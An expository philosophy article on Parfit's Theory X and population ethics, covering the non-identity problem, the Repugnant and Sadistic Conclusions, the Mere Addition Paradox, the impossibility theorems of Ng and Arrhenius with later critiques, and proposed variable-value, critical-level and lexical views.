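# Parfit's Theory X: the search for an acceptable population axiology

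## What Parfit asked of Theory X

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live and who they will be. Its central aim is to find a population axiology, a ranking of possible populations by how good they are, including populations that differ in size and membership. Such a ranking compares outcomes rather than acts, so it can place a history without the Lisbon earthquake above one with it, even though nobody chose the earthquake. It does not by itself determine whether a couple should have a child, because rights, promises and the burden on the parents also matter.

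Much of the field goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he looked for a new theory of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with benefiting people and protecting them from harm. He called it Theory X. He did not find it, and Yew-Kwang Ng and others later offered proofs that nobody can.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life with positive welfare is worth living, and one with negative welfare is worse than neutral. Parfit usually wrote of "the quality of life" instead. He left open what it consists in and thought that comparisons of it are rough even in principle. Putting numbers on it is a simplification that he sometimes used.

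The two simplest axiologies are the total view and the average view. On the total view, one population is better than another if and only if its total welfare is greater. On the average view, it is better if and only if its average welfare is higher. The two views always agree about populations of equal size, since the total is the average multiplied by the number of people, but they can disagree when the sizes differ. For example, ten people at welfare 10 have a higher average than twenty people at welfare 6, but a lower total (100 rather than 120).

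### The non-identity problem

Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit infers that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Any child they had later instead would have been someone else.

Suppose a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start, with bad effects that last throughout the child's life, but the life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Most people who consider the case think that waiting would have been better. The reason cannot be the obvious one, that she has made things worse for her child, because this child would otherwise never have existed, and a life worth living is not worse than never existing. Parfit called the difficulty of saying what is wrong with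 such a choice the non-identity problem.

An appeal to the child's rights does little to support an objection to a teenage girl's choice to have a child. Parfit recalls that when a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man replied with an angry letter to *The Times*. His mother had been 14 when she had him, and although the early years had been hard for both of them, he was glad to be alive. Even if he had a right to a good start in life, he could say that he waived it, and an objection to his mother's choice based on that right would then fail.

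The problem also arises for whole societies. In Parfit's case of Depletion, a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it uses them up, the quality of life is slightly higher for two centuries (three, in the first edition), then much lower for many centuries than it would have been under conservation. But the policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under both policies. Parfit illustrates this by asking how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. The later people owe their existence to depletion, and their lives are worth living, so depletion is worse for no one who ever lives. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, imagines polling everyone who exists after the community chooses depletion, all of whom would have reason to be glad of the choice.

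Parfit thought the case refuted the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. He went further and held that it makes no moral difference whether particular people are worse off. He tested this view with a choice between two medical programmes when there is money for only one.

- The first programme tests pregnant women for a condition that would handicap the child, and treats it.
- The second tests women who plan to conceive. Some have an untreatable condition with the same effect, which disappears within two months, and the programme advises them to wait.

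Either programme would give 1,000 couples a year a healthy child instead of a handicapped one. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, who could have been cured, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. He reports that he knew more people who agreed than disagreed, which is weak evidence. He also argued that the handicapped children whom doctors could have cured are no worse off than the others, provided that they never learn of the missed cure.

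### Claim Q and where it stops

Parfit's first explanation of what is wrong with depletion is the Same Number Quality Claim, or Q. Under Q, if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the outcome whose people would be worse off is the worse one. (The first edition had "bad", which Parfit changed to "worse" in a reprint. The argument needs only a comparison.) Q applies whether or not the same people would live in both outcomes. It therefore implies the expected conclusion about the girl, and about depletion too if the two policies lead to the same number of people.

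Policies on that scale would rarely leave the number of people unchanged. Suppose that conservation leads to 10 billion people at welfare 80, and depletion to 15 billion at welfare 60. Q doesn't apply, because the numbers differ. Asking which theory lies behind Q doesn't settle the matter either, because the total view and the average view both imply Q but disagree about this case. The total view favours depletion, by 900 billion to 800 billion, and the average view favours conservation, by 80 to 60. Parfit introduced the name Theory X at this point, for whatever principle or set of principles explains Q and also covers cases in which the numbers differ.

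### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view is the natural candidate. Let A be a population of 10 billion people with excellent lives, each at welfare 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Let Z be a population of people whose lives are barely worth living, each at welfare 1. The total view ranks Z above A if Z has more than 1 trillion people.

The result does not depend on these figures. A population at any low but positive level *e* ranks above *n* people at a high level *h* once it has more than *nh/e* members, which is always a finite number. This leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. He compares Z to a heap of milk bottles with a single drop in each, which might together hold more milk than anything else.

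Parfit grants that no one will ever choose between A and Z, but he thinks this impossibility is shallow, a matter of limited resources. He contrasts Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gets so much out of every resource that, on the total view, we should sacrifice everyone else to it. Its life would have to be millions of times better than any we know, and we may doubt that we can imagine such a life. To imagine Z, we need only imagine a drab life and a great many people living it. I think this argument works better for the quality of the lives than for their number, since nobody pictures a trillion people, but Z is still easier to imagine than Nozick's monster.

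Another complaint is that the total view treats people as mere containers for happiness. Parfit shows that a defender can restate the view in terms of what is good for people. Suppose that causing someone to exist with a life worth living benefits that person. Parfit thought that both this claim and its denial were defensible. If the claim is true, the best outcome might be the one that gives people the greatest sum of benefits. Each person in Z receives very little, but Z has enough people to be the best outcome on this principle too.

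### Why the average view is no refuge

The average view ranks A above Z, by 100 to 1, and it implies Q. Parfit still rejected it. His most vivid objection is Hell Three, a case in which a few sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and the victims cannot kill themselves. The tyrants truthfully promise that if their victims have children, those children will suffer slightly less.

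Suppose a million victims are each at −100, leaving the tyrants out of the sum. Adding a million children at −99 raises the average from −100 to −99.5, so the average view counts this as an improvement. The total view counts it as worse, because the sum falls from −100 million to −199 million. Chappell concludes from the case that any plausible population axiology must count adding miserable lives as bad in itself.

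The average view also has implausible implications about happy lives. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether a new child makes the world better depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. As Parfit remarks, research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to a decision about having children.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Giving up both views is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because an argument that assumes neither leads towards it. Parfit compares four populations. He puts the level in B at about four-fifths of the level in A; the other figures here are illustrative.

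| Population | Who lives | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, and 10 billion at 50 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |
| Divided B | two separate groups of 10 billion, all at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 |
| B | 20 billion together, all at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and a second group whose lives are also worth living. Neither group knows of the other. Parfit's example of A+ is the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and A is the same world with the Americas empty. A+ does not seem worse than A, because it seems hard to say that the extra people should never have lived when their lives are worth living and they affect no one else. This is the Mere Addition Principle: adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. A+ does contain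 inequality, but Parfit answers that not every way of avoiding inequality is an improvement, since it would be better if the extra people were as well off as the rest, but not if they had never existed.

**From A+ to Divided B.** A natural change now makes each person in the better-off group worse off by 20 and each person in the worse-off group better off by 30. The change is better in terms of equality, because the inequality disappears, and in terms of beneficence, because the worse-off gain more than the better-off lose. Divided B is therefore better than A+. Anyone who denies this has to give the fortunes of the best-off more weight than those of the worst-off, which Parfit calls the Elitist View.

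**From Divided B to B.** The two groups come into contact, and nobody's welfare changes. B is as good as Divided B.

So B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A. It follows that B is not worse than A, because if it were, A+, which is worse than B, would also be worse than A. Yet many people, Parfit among them, were inclined to think that B is worse than A, since it has twice as many people but all of them are worse off. We must therefore reject one of the three judgements. Parfit adds that we cannot reject one merely because it conflicts with the other two, since the same is true of each. To reject the judgement that A+ is not worse than A, for example, we have to find it believable, comparing only A and A+, that the extra lives made things worse.

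Some critics object that A+ is worse than A because it can turn into B. Parfit answers by placing A+ in the distant past, perhaps the ninth century, and stipulating that it never turned into B. How A+ compares with A can hardly depend on a third state of affairs that never came about.

By itself, the argument does not establish the Repugnant Conclusion, because "not worse than" need not mean "at least as good as". For example, it may be that neither a particular novelist nor a particular poet is a worse writer than the other, and that a second, slightly better poet is still not better than the novelist. If populations compare in this rough way, one can hold that B is not worse than A, and C is not worse than B, but C is worse than A.

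Parfit then blocked this way out with a second version of the argument. It starts with a world of 20 billion people who are all extremely well off. In a second world, 20 billion people are even better off, and enormous numbers of others, far away, have lives that are worth living but poor. The second world seems better than the first, not merely no worse. In each later step, a better-off group loses a little and an equally large worse-off group gains much more. Each step is an improvement unless we accept the Elitist View. The series ends with a vast population whose lives are all poor. Because "better than" is transitive, this population is better than the original 20 billion.

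### The Absurd Conclusion

One way to keep A above Z is to limit how much value extra happy lives can add within any one period. On this theory, it always matters how well off people are, but a population of 10 billion has in effect reached the limit on the value of numbers. Z can therefore never be better than A, however many people it contains. Parfit thought that most people believe something like this about the world they live in.

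Suffering is a problem for the view that value has a ceiling. Parfit imagines Hell One, in which ten innocent people each suffer agony for fifty years, and Hell Two, in which ten million do so for fifty years less a day. Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much agony and is surely worse. If the badness of suffering also had a ceiling, then beyond a certain point one more person in agony would not matter at all, which Parfit found much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. The theory therefore limits the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering.

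Imagine a very large future population in which almost everyone lives far better than most people today, but one person in every 10 billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. Suppose that the happy lives in any century can add at most 1,000 units of value, that 10 billion people are enough to reach this limit, and that each wretched life subtracts 1 unit. Suppose also that the population consists of 10,000 groups of 10 billion people.

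- If each group lives in a different century, every century scores 999, and the future as a whole scores almost 10 million.
- If all the groups live in the same century, on many Earth-like planets, the happy lives add only 1,000 and the wretched lives subtract 10,000. The future scores −9,000, which is worse than if none of these people had lived.

The two futures contain the same number of lives, of the same quality, and differ only in when those lives are lived. Parfit used the name "the Absurd Conclusion" for the claim that one of these futures would be very good and the other very bad.

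It has had far less attention than his other problems. Beard and Kaczmarek argue in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that the problem is not really about time. Even if the ceiling applies to the whole of history instead of to each century, a very good population can still become very bad when more groups exactly like it are added. They seem right to me, which means that the fault lies in limiting the value of good lives without limiting the badness of bad ones. But if we remove the limit on good lives, the Repugnant Conclusion may return. Parfit tried two further repairs, one that gives no weight to extra lives below a certain quality and one on which no number of mediocre lives could outweigh a single blissful one. Each left him with milder forms of both conclusions.

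### The four requirements

On page 443 Parfit lists four things Theory X must do: solve the non-identity problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoid the Absurd Conclusion, and solve the Mere Addition Paradox. Elsewhere he also asks that it have acceptable implications in every choice we ever make. His list leaves out a demand that many people make, which is to explain why it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be wretched although there is no moral reason to have a child whose life would be happy.

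Parfit also admitted that he had not discovered Theory X. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had said that the first word of his own book was "Ethics" and the last was "failure". Parfit wrote that "failure" could have been the last word of Part Four, the part of his book on future generations, but he believed that "if they tried, others could succeed".

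## Ng's and Arrhenius's proofs that the demands conflict

In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied to Parfit that Theory X does not exist, because two principles that are hard to deny together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. According to the first, the Mere Addition Principle from Parfit's paradox, merely adding lives worth living does not make a population worse. According to the second, which Ng called Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. We can accept this second principle without valuing equality for its own sake, as long as we don't count equality against a population that is also better off on average.

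The proof compares three populations.

| Population | Who lives | Sum | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 100, and 199 million at 0.5 | 199.5 million | 0.9975 |
| Z | 200 million at 1 | 200 million | 1 |

By the Mere Addition Principle, A+ is not worse than A. By Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, Z is better than A+, since it has the same number of people, perfect equality and higher average welfare. Because "better than" is transitive, Z is not worse than A, as in Parfit's paradox.

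To show that Z is better than A, as the Repugnant Conclusion claims, the proof also needs a complete ordering, meaning that for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. A+ is then at least as good as A, and since Z is better than A+, Z is also better than A. In an incomplete ordering, A and Z might be unranked. Ng thought the conclusion that Z is not worse than A was already repugnant enough.

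The argument also works with other figures. Adding any number of people greater than 198 million at 0.5 would be enough, and we can reach an even drabber Z by adding more people at a lower level. *No Theory X in Shining Armour*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Ng's example, in which a billion trillion people at 1 unit each join a billion people at a billion units each, and everyone then moves to 1.01.

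Ng accepted the Repugnant Conclusion and attributed its bad reputation to partiality and a poor grasp of large numbers. He imagines three worlds: one being with 100 billion units of welfare, a billion people with 200 each, and a billion billion people with 0.001 each. Most people like the middle world best. Ng argues that they like it because it resembles their own, and that anyone who impartially prefers it to the first should prefer the third to both, since the sum rises each time. But this argument works only on people who prefer the middle world because of its sum. Someone who prefers it because a billion people live good lives has no reason to prefer the third.

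### Parfit's doubts and the Sadistic Conclusion

Ng counted the Mere Addition Principle among Parfit's requirements, but Parfit had asked only for a solution to the Mere Addition Paradox, and rejecting the principle is one way to solve it. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) reports that Parfit, in correspondence, doubted the principle where the added people are much worse off than the rest. Parfit wrote that most people find it easy to believe that A+ is worse than A if the added people's lives are only just worth living, as they are in Ng's A+. Parfit also wondered whether Non-Anti-Egalitarianism holds when the good things in life are of much poorer quality in the equal population. Arrhenius replies that we can stipulate that both populations have the same good things, differently distributed.

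Arrhenius therefore dropped the Mere Addition Principle and asked what else would have to be given up. He replaced it with the demand to avoid what he named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare. The average view implies this conclusion. If a million people each have a welfare of 100, adding another million at 1 lowers the average to 50.5, whereas adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 99.9998, so the average view favours adding the person with negative welfare.

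Arrhenius proved that no complete ordering avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion, satisfies a slightly weakened form of Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, and meets three further conditions:

- Dominance: of two populations of the same size, the first is better if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the second.
- The Addition Principle: if it is bad to add certain people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still.
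- Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: for some number of excellent lives, adding them together with one slightly negative life is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are all barely worth living.

The proof uses four barely positive levels of welfare, numbered 1 to 4 from lowest to highest. Let A be an excellent population that is at least as good as any population of barely good lives. We can add to A either a small group at level 4 or a larger crowd at level 3. If the crowd is large enough, A plus the crowd has an average below 4, so a population with everyone at level 4 is at least as good as it. A is at least as good as that level 4 population, so adding the crowd does not improve on A. If adding the small group were worse than adding the crowd, it would be bad, and by the Addition Principle adding the crowd would be at least as bad, contradicting the assumption that adding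 the small group is worse. So adding the small group is at least as good as adding the crowd.

The proof next replaces the small group with excellent lives and one slightly negative life, which is at least as good by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. It then replaces the negative life with a vast number of people at level 1, which is at least as good if the Sadistic Conclusion is false. Finally, it puts everyone at level 2, which is at least as good because it makes welfare equal and raises the average. With suitable numbers, this last population is the same size as A plus the crowd at level 3, and it would have to be at least as good. But everyone in it is worse off, which violates Dominance.

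Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition Is Equivalent to Avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, argue that any plausible ordering of populations satisfies Mere Addition if and only if it avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. If they are right, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is no weaker a demand than Mere Addition. The argument is intuitive. If adding some happy people makes things worse by a definite amount, then it would be better to add one person whose life is barely below neutral, since that presumably changes very little. This is the Sadistic Conclusion.

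A better way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to let the ordering be incomplete, so that some populations cannot be ranked against each other. The proof requires a population A that is at least as good as every population of barely good lives, but avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion guarantees only an A that none of them is better than. Arrhenius concedes the point but asks what could make two populations incomparable if welfare is all that counts. One answer is that we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's, but that would leave far too many populations unranked. His question is fair but does not refute the reply, and he went on to prove theorems that do not require a complete ordering.

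### The theorem of 2011

The best known of these is in Arrhenius (2011), *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. It also replaces the Repugnant Conclusion with the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. This is the claim that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and lives barely worth living. On the total view, for example, 10 billion people at welfare level 100 are worse than 10 billion at −100 together with any number above 2 trillion at 1.

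One can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject this one, perhaps because suffering matters more than happiness. So the theorem binds even people who have made their peace with the Repugnant Conclusion, as long as they stop there. Defenders of the total view do not stop there, and they escape by rejecting the last of the five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
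- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, however badly off, does not make things worse overall if enough others rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person does not make things worse overall if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
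- Weak Quality Addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

These demands are weak. For instance, the negative lives in Weak Non-Sadism could be a trillion lives of torture. None of the five demands uses a sum or an average, so they apply even if we can only rank lives by welfare, not measure it. Arrhenius contrasts his result with Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining individual preferences into a social ranking. The standard way to avoid Arrow's result is to allow comparisons of welfare between people, but Arrhenius's contradiction remains even if we know everything about everyone's welfare.

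The contradiction comes from applying Non-Elitism repeatedly. Suppose that one person is at 100 and everyone else is at 1, that a loss of one unit is slight, and, generously, that raising a single worse-off person is always enough to make up for it. By Non-Elitism, two people at 99 are at least as good as one at 100 and one at 1. Those two can then drop to 98 if, for each of them, another person rises from 1 to 98, which gives four people at 98. The number doubles with every unit lost, and after 98 rounds there are about 3 × 10²⁹ people at level 2. Each round exchanges slight losses for gains at least as large, but together the rounds lower one person by 98 units and raise everyone else by only one unit each.

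General Non-Extreme Priority can also be applied repeatedly. One person's welfare falls from 3 to −100 in 103 slight steps, and at each step another group rises from barely good lives to excellent ones. Arrhenius combines both results in a circle of five populations, in which welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely positive.

| Population | Who lives | Why it is at least as good as the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
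| 1 | many excellent lives and some terrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 2 | fewer excellent lives, everyone else at level 3 | Weak Quality Addition, with General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 3 | a vast number of people, all at level 3 | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 4 | the same number, all at level 1 or 2 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 5 | the excellent lives of population 1, and a vast number at level 1 | Weak Non-Sadism (the next is population 1 again) |

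Since population 3 is strictly better than population 4, going once round the circle makes population 1 better than itself.

The step from population 2 to population 3 originally contained a mistake, which Thomas (2016) found and repaired in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. Arrhenius let the number of terrible lives in Weak Quality Addition depend on who else exists, but that number is needed in the proof to determine the rest of the population. The repair is to set the number first, as in the list above. This makes the condition slightly stronger, though Thomas thinks violating it is still about as repugnant.

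### Can small steps lead everywhere?

Descending from 100 to 2 by slight losses requires finite fine-grainedness, the assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any other. Arrhenius supports this assumption by arguing that we cannot distinguish ever finer differences between lives, so there are only finitely many levels between any two. He adds that if there are infinitely many, we can still choose a finite sequence of them in which each level is as close to the next as we like.

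Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, objects that neither argument works. Welfare levels could be represented by pairs of whole numbers, ranked by the first number, with the second used only to break ties. Every level would then have a next one up, but climbing from (1, 1) one level at a time would lead to (1, 2), (1, 3) and so on for ever, and never to (2, 1). Limits on how finely we can distinguish lives therefore do not show that finitely many steps connect any two levels. A ladder doesn't help either, because wherever we place the rungs, one gap will be large.

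The philosopher Roger Crisp gives an example in which welfare might not be finitely fine-grained. A soul in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with only mild sensual pleasure. The angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day improves the oyster's life by the same small amount and that no number of days makes it as good as Haydn's. This does not refute finite fine-grainedness, since some other series of slight improvements might make the oyster's life as good as Haydn's. To reject it, we would also have to believe that goods such as love, autonomy or meaning always make more than a slight difference.

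Anyone who believes this can adopt a lexical view, on which enough of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one. In the simplest version, each life gets a pair of numbers, the first for higher goods and the second for lower goods, and we add up each kind separately across the population. Ten Haydns at (5, 0) come to (50, 0), and a trillion oysters at (0, 1) come to (0, 1 trillion), so the Haydns are better. This view satisfies all five of Arrhenius's conditions. A slight loss takes away only lower goods, and enough gains elsewhere can always make up for it. Excellent lives add higher goods and terrible lives subtract them, and no number of small pleasures can outweigh either change. But repeating slight losses never brings a Haydn down to the level of an oyster, because they take away only lower goods.

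Carlson shows that this view is a counterexample to four of Arrhenius's six theorems. The other two include a condition that the view violates. Under that condition, giving enough people one extra second of mild pleasure can matter at least as much as raising a great many people to the best lives imaginable. Carlson finds the condition easy to reject, and Arrhenius's argument for it again relies on finite fine-grainedness.

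An obvious objection is that love, autonomy and meaning seem to come in degrees, so if two lives differ only by a trace of autonomy, one can't be much better than the other. Carlson replies that an excellent life may need a combination of goods (friendship, knowledge, freedom, the development of one's talents), none of which is superior by itself. A life that lacks one of them can keep improving in other ways without ever becoming excellent. This is only a sketch of a theory of welfare, but it is plausible enough that an impossibility proof should not simply assume it is false.

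### Small risks instead of small losses

Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, accepts Carlson's objection but gets around it by considering rankings of prospects, each of which may lead to different populations with different probabilities. This works because probability has no gaps, even if welfare does. In practice, we also need to rank prospects, because we never know for certain which population a choice will produce. A minister deciding whether to make childcare cheaper, for example, does not know how many children will be born either way.

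Thornley therefore replaces slight losses with slight increases in the risk of a loss, which may itself be large. In the risky version of Non-Elitism, one person becomes very slightly more likely to drop from a life with autonomy to a life of mere sensual pleasure, and in exchange some number of worse-off people gain a little pleasure for certain. The increase in risk can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of ever having landed heads. Surely enough pleasure for enough people could make up for so small an increase in risk.

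If benefits to others can compensate for a small increase in one person's risk of losing autonomy, the argument can again proceed by small steps. Suppose each step raises the risk by one in *k*. After *k* steps the person is certain to lose autonomy, and *k* groups of people have received compensating benefits. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point, so the original Non-Elitism holds even across the gap that was supposed to block it. The same reasoning restores General Non-Extreme Priority, and Arrhenius's proof then works as before. Thornley repairs the other five theorems in a similar way.

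The simple lexical view has to reject the risky version of Non-Elitism. If we weight goods by their probability, even a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of losing a higher good counts as a loss of higher goods, which no amount of pleasure for any number of people can outweigh. This is hard to accept, since people who drive to dinner take a much larger risk of losing everything for the sake of a pleasant evening. A defender could object that the condition has to hold at every starting risk, including the final step to certainty, but would then have to explain why the same tiny increase in risk matters so much more at one step than at another.

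Thornley's proof, like the others, assumes that betterness is transitive. For those who reject transitivity, Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, restates the conditions of a simpler theorem, close to Ng's, as claims about which choices are wrong. He shows that these claims together imply that in some situations every available choice is wrong.

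## Theories that give up one of the premises

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Ng accepted the conclusion of his own proof. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, makes a fuller case for accepting it, starting from a version of the proof in which the original people also gain.

| Population | Who lives | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 million |
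| Z | the same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the added people have lives worth living, so A+ seems better than A, not merely no worse. Z is better than A+ by Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, so Z is better than A. The proof no longer needs a complete ordering.

Huemer supports the first step with a principle about self-interest: if everyone who would exist in either world would rationally prefer A+, then A+ is better. The original people gain a unit each, and the added people would rather live at level 1 than not at all. Even if we ignore the added people because they exist in only one of the worlds, A+ is better for everyone else. An opponent has to say that A+ is worse although it is worse for nobody. Parfit said the same about depletion, but the alternative to depletion contained other people with much better lives, whereas the alternative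 to A+ contains only the original million, slightly worse off.

Huemer also tries to explain why we recoil from Z. We may compare the worlds by asking which we would rather live in, which ignores how many people each contains. We cannot picture large numbers, and the promise of a billion years of pleasure hardly excites us more than the promise of a million. We underestimate how small amounts add up: people are more willing to wear seat belts when they hear the risk of injury over a lifetime than when they hear the risk per trip. And we easily mistake a slightly good life for a bad one, for example by imagining how bored we would be. Huemer also points out that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, which almost nobody guesses. This illustration is weaker, because it shows that we misjudge repeated doubling, whereas the value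 in Z comes from addition.

If these explanations are right, we would recoil from Z even if it were better than A, so our reaction is poor evidence. The argument that Z is better comes from the proof, not from these explanations. Huemer also accepts the total view, and with it the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

One can also take the Repugnant Conclusion less seriously without believing it. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, a joint statement in *Utilitas* by 29 researchers, including Ng, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) argue that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. According to a summary of the statement, some signatories think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would not matter much, and others think it makes no sense. The statement leaves open whether Z is better than A.

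### Letting extra lives count for less

Ng also described a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by dropping the Mere Addition Principle, though he preferred the total view. He called it Theory X′. It is a variable-value view, on which additional lives count for less as the population grows. The value of a population of *n* people is its average welfare multiplied by

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹,

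where *k* is a number between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.9, the first person adds 1 to f(n), the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, and the sum never reaches 10. Ten billion people at 100 therefore score almost 1,000, while people at level 1 can never score as much as 10, however many there are. For small populations the theory resembles the total view, and for large ones the average view.

It also has the average view's problems. Arrhenius gives an example with *k* = 0.9 in which we can add either one person with negative welfare or two with positive welfare.

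| Population | f(n) | Average | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one person at 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| with one more at −1 | 1.9 | 49.5 | about 94 |
| with two more at 1 | 2.71 | 34 | about 92 |

Theory X′ implies that adding the unhappy person is better, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. Ng thought the theory met Parfit's requirements except for Mere Addition. Arrhenius doubts this because, when the population is large, the theory also implies that it is better to add slightly less tormented children in Hell Three. That implication was one of Parfit's reasons for rejecting the average view.

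Ng's remedy was to choose a *k* close to 1, so that the Mere Addition Principle holds in the most compelling cases. A calibration argument, modelled on one about attitudes to risk, shows how close *k* would have to be. Suppose that human history will contain 10 trillion people with an average welfare of 200, and that we can add one person at 100, an excellent life by today's standards, without affecting anyone else. Surely this would not make history worse. Theory X′ has this implication only if *k* differs from 1 by no more than about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³.

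With a *k* that close to 1, Theory X′ is nearly the total view. It ranks 1.07 trillion people at level 1 above 10 billion people at 100, while on the total view just over 1 trillion would be enough. On Theory X′ the Repugnant Conclusion is still false, because some larger population at 100 (about 80 billion people, if *k* is as low as the example allows) is better than any number of people at level 1. But anyone who finds the total view's ranking repugnant in the case of 10 billion people will hardly be reassured by a theory that only raises the number required at level 1 by 7%. One could avoid this problem by limiting how much any one person's welfare can count, but then great gains to people who are already very well off would add almost nothing.

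Theodore Sider's variant keeps the Mere Addition Principle by discounting people individually. Among people with positive welfare, the best-off person's welfare counts fully, the next person's is multiplied by *k*, the next by *k*², and so on. With *k* = 0.9, two people at 100 score 190, but one at 110 and one at 89 score 190.1, although the second pair is less equal and has less total welfare. The variant therefore violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, and Sider did not endorse it. Negative welfare is discounted in the same way, starting with the worst-off person. The variant therefore implies that adding one more tormented person, together with one person whose life is barely worth living, improves a world full of tormented people.

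Critical-level views drop the Mere Addition Principle in another way, by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results. If the amount is 10, a life at 5 counts as −5, and more than 22 million such lives are worse than a million lives at −100. In *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought "Sadistic Conclusion" an unfair name for results like this, since people who accept them would still regret the lives of suffering. But he could not see how such a view could be true.

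### Parfit's last proposals

Parfit's own proposal in that article is a lexical view, on which many lives of some high quality are better than any number of lives that are worth living but in certain ways much less good. He had made a similar proposal in the 1980s, when he suggested that no gain in welfare could make up for losing the best things in life, such as great art and deep love. But it was difficult to say where the best things end, since Haydn's music is only slightly less good than Mozart's. In 2016 he tried to solve this by treating many comparisons as rough, like the one between the novelist and the poet. For instance, there is no scale on which five minutes of ecstasy are exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

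Beard and Kaczmarek show how this applies to the last version of the Mere Addition Paradox that Parfit considered.

| Population | Who lives |
| --- | --- |
| A | N people at 100 |
| Raised A+ | N people at 101, and a million times as many at 95 |
| B | as many people as in Raised A+, all at 99 |

Raised A+ seems better than A, and B seems better than Raised A+. If so, B is better than A, and similar steps lead from B down to Z. Parfit denies that B is better than Raised A+. B has more welfare than Raised A+, and it is more equally distributed, but the best things in people's lives are slightly less good. He concludes that the two are only "imprecisely equally good". This relation is not transitive, so a series of such steps can end in a much worse outcome.

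In the step Parfit rejects, a million people gain 4 units for every person who loses 2. He admits that it is hard to deny that this is an improvement, but he finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe. In 1984 he said that we cannot reject one judgement in the paradox merely because it conflicts with the others. Imprecision gives him a further reason, but it is doubtful that anyone would apply it here without knowing that the series leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Fanciullo argues in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion* that the view still has two objectionable implications, one of them nearly identical to the conclusion it was meant to avoid.

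Parfit's other late proposal concerns the non-identity problem. On 1 January 2017, the day before he died, he submitted an unfinished draft, published as *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017). In it, he calls his earlier appeal to impersonal principles such as Q a bad mistake. He argues that coming into existence with a good life benefits a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. On this view, the 14-year-old girl's choice is worse because it benefits her child less than waiting would have benefited a different child.

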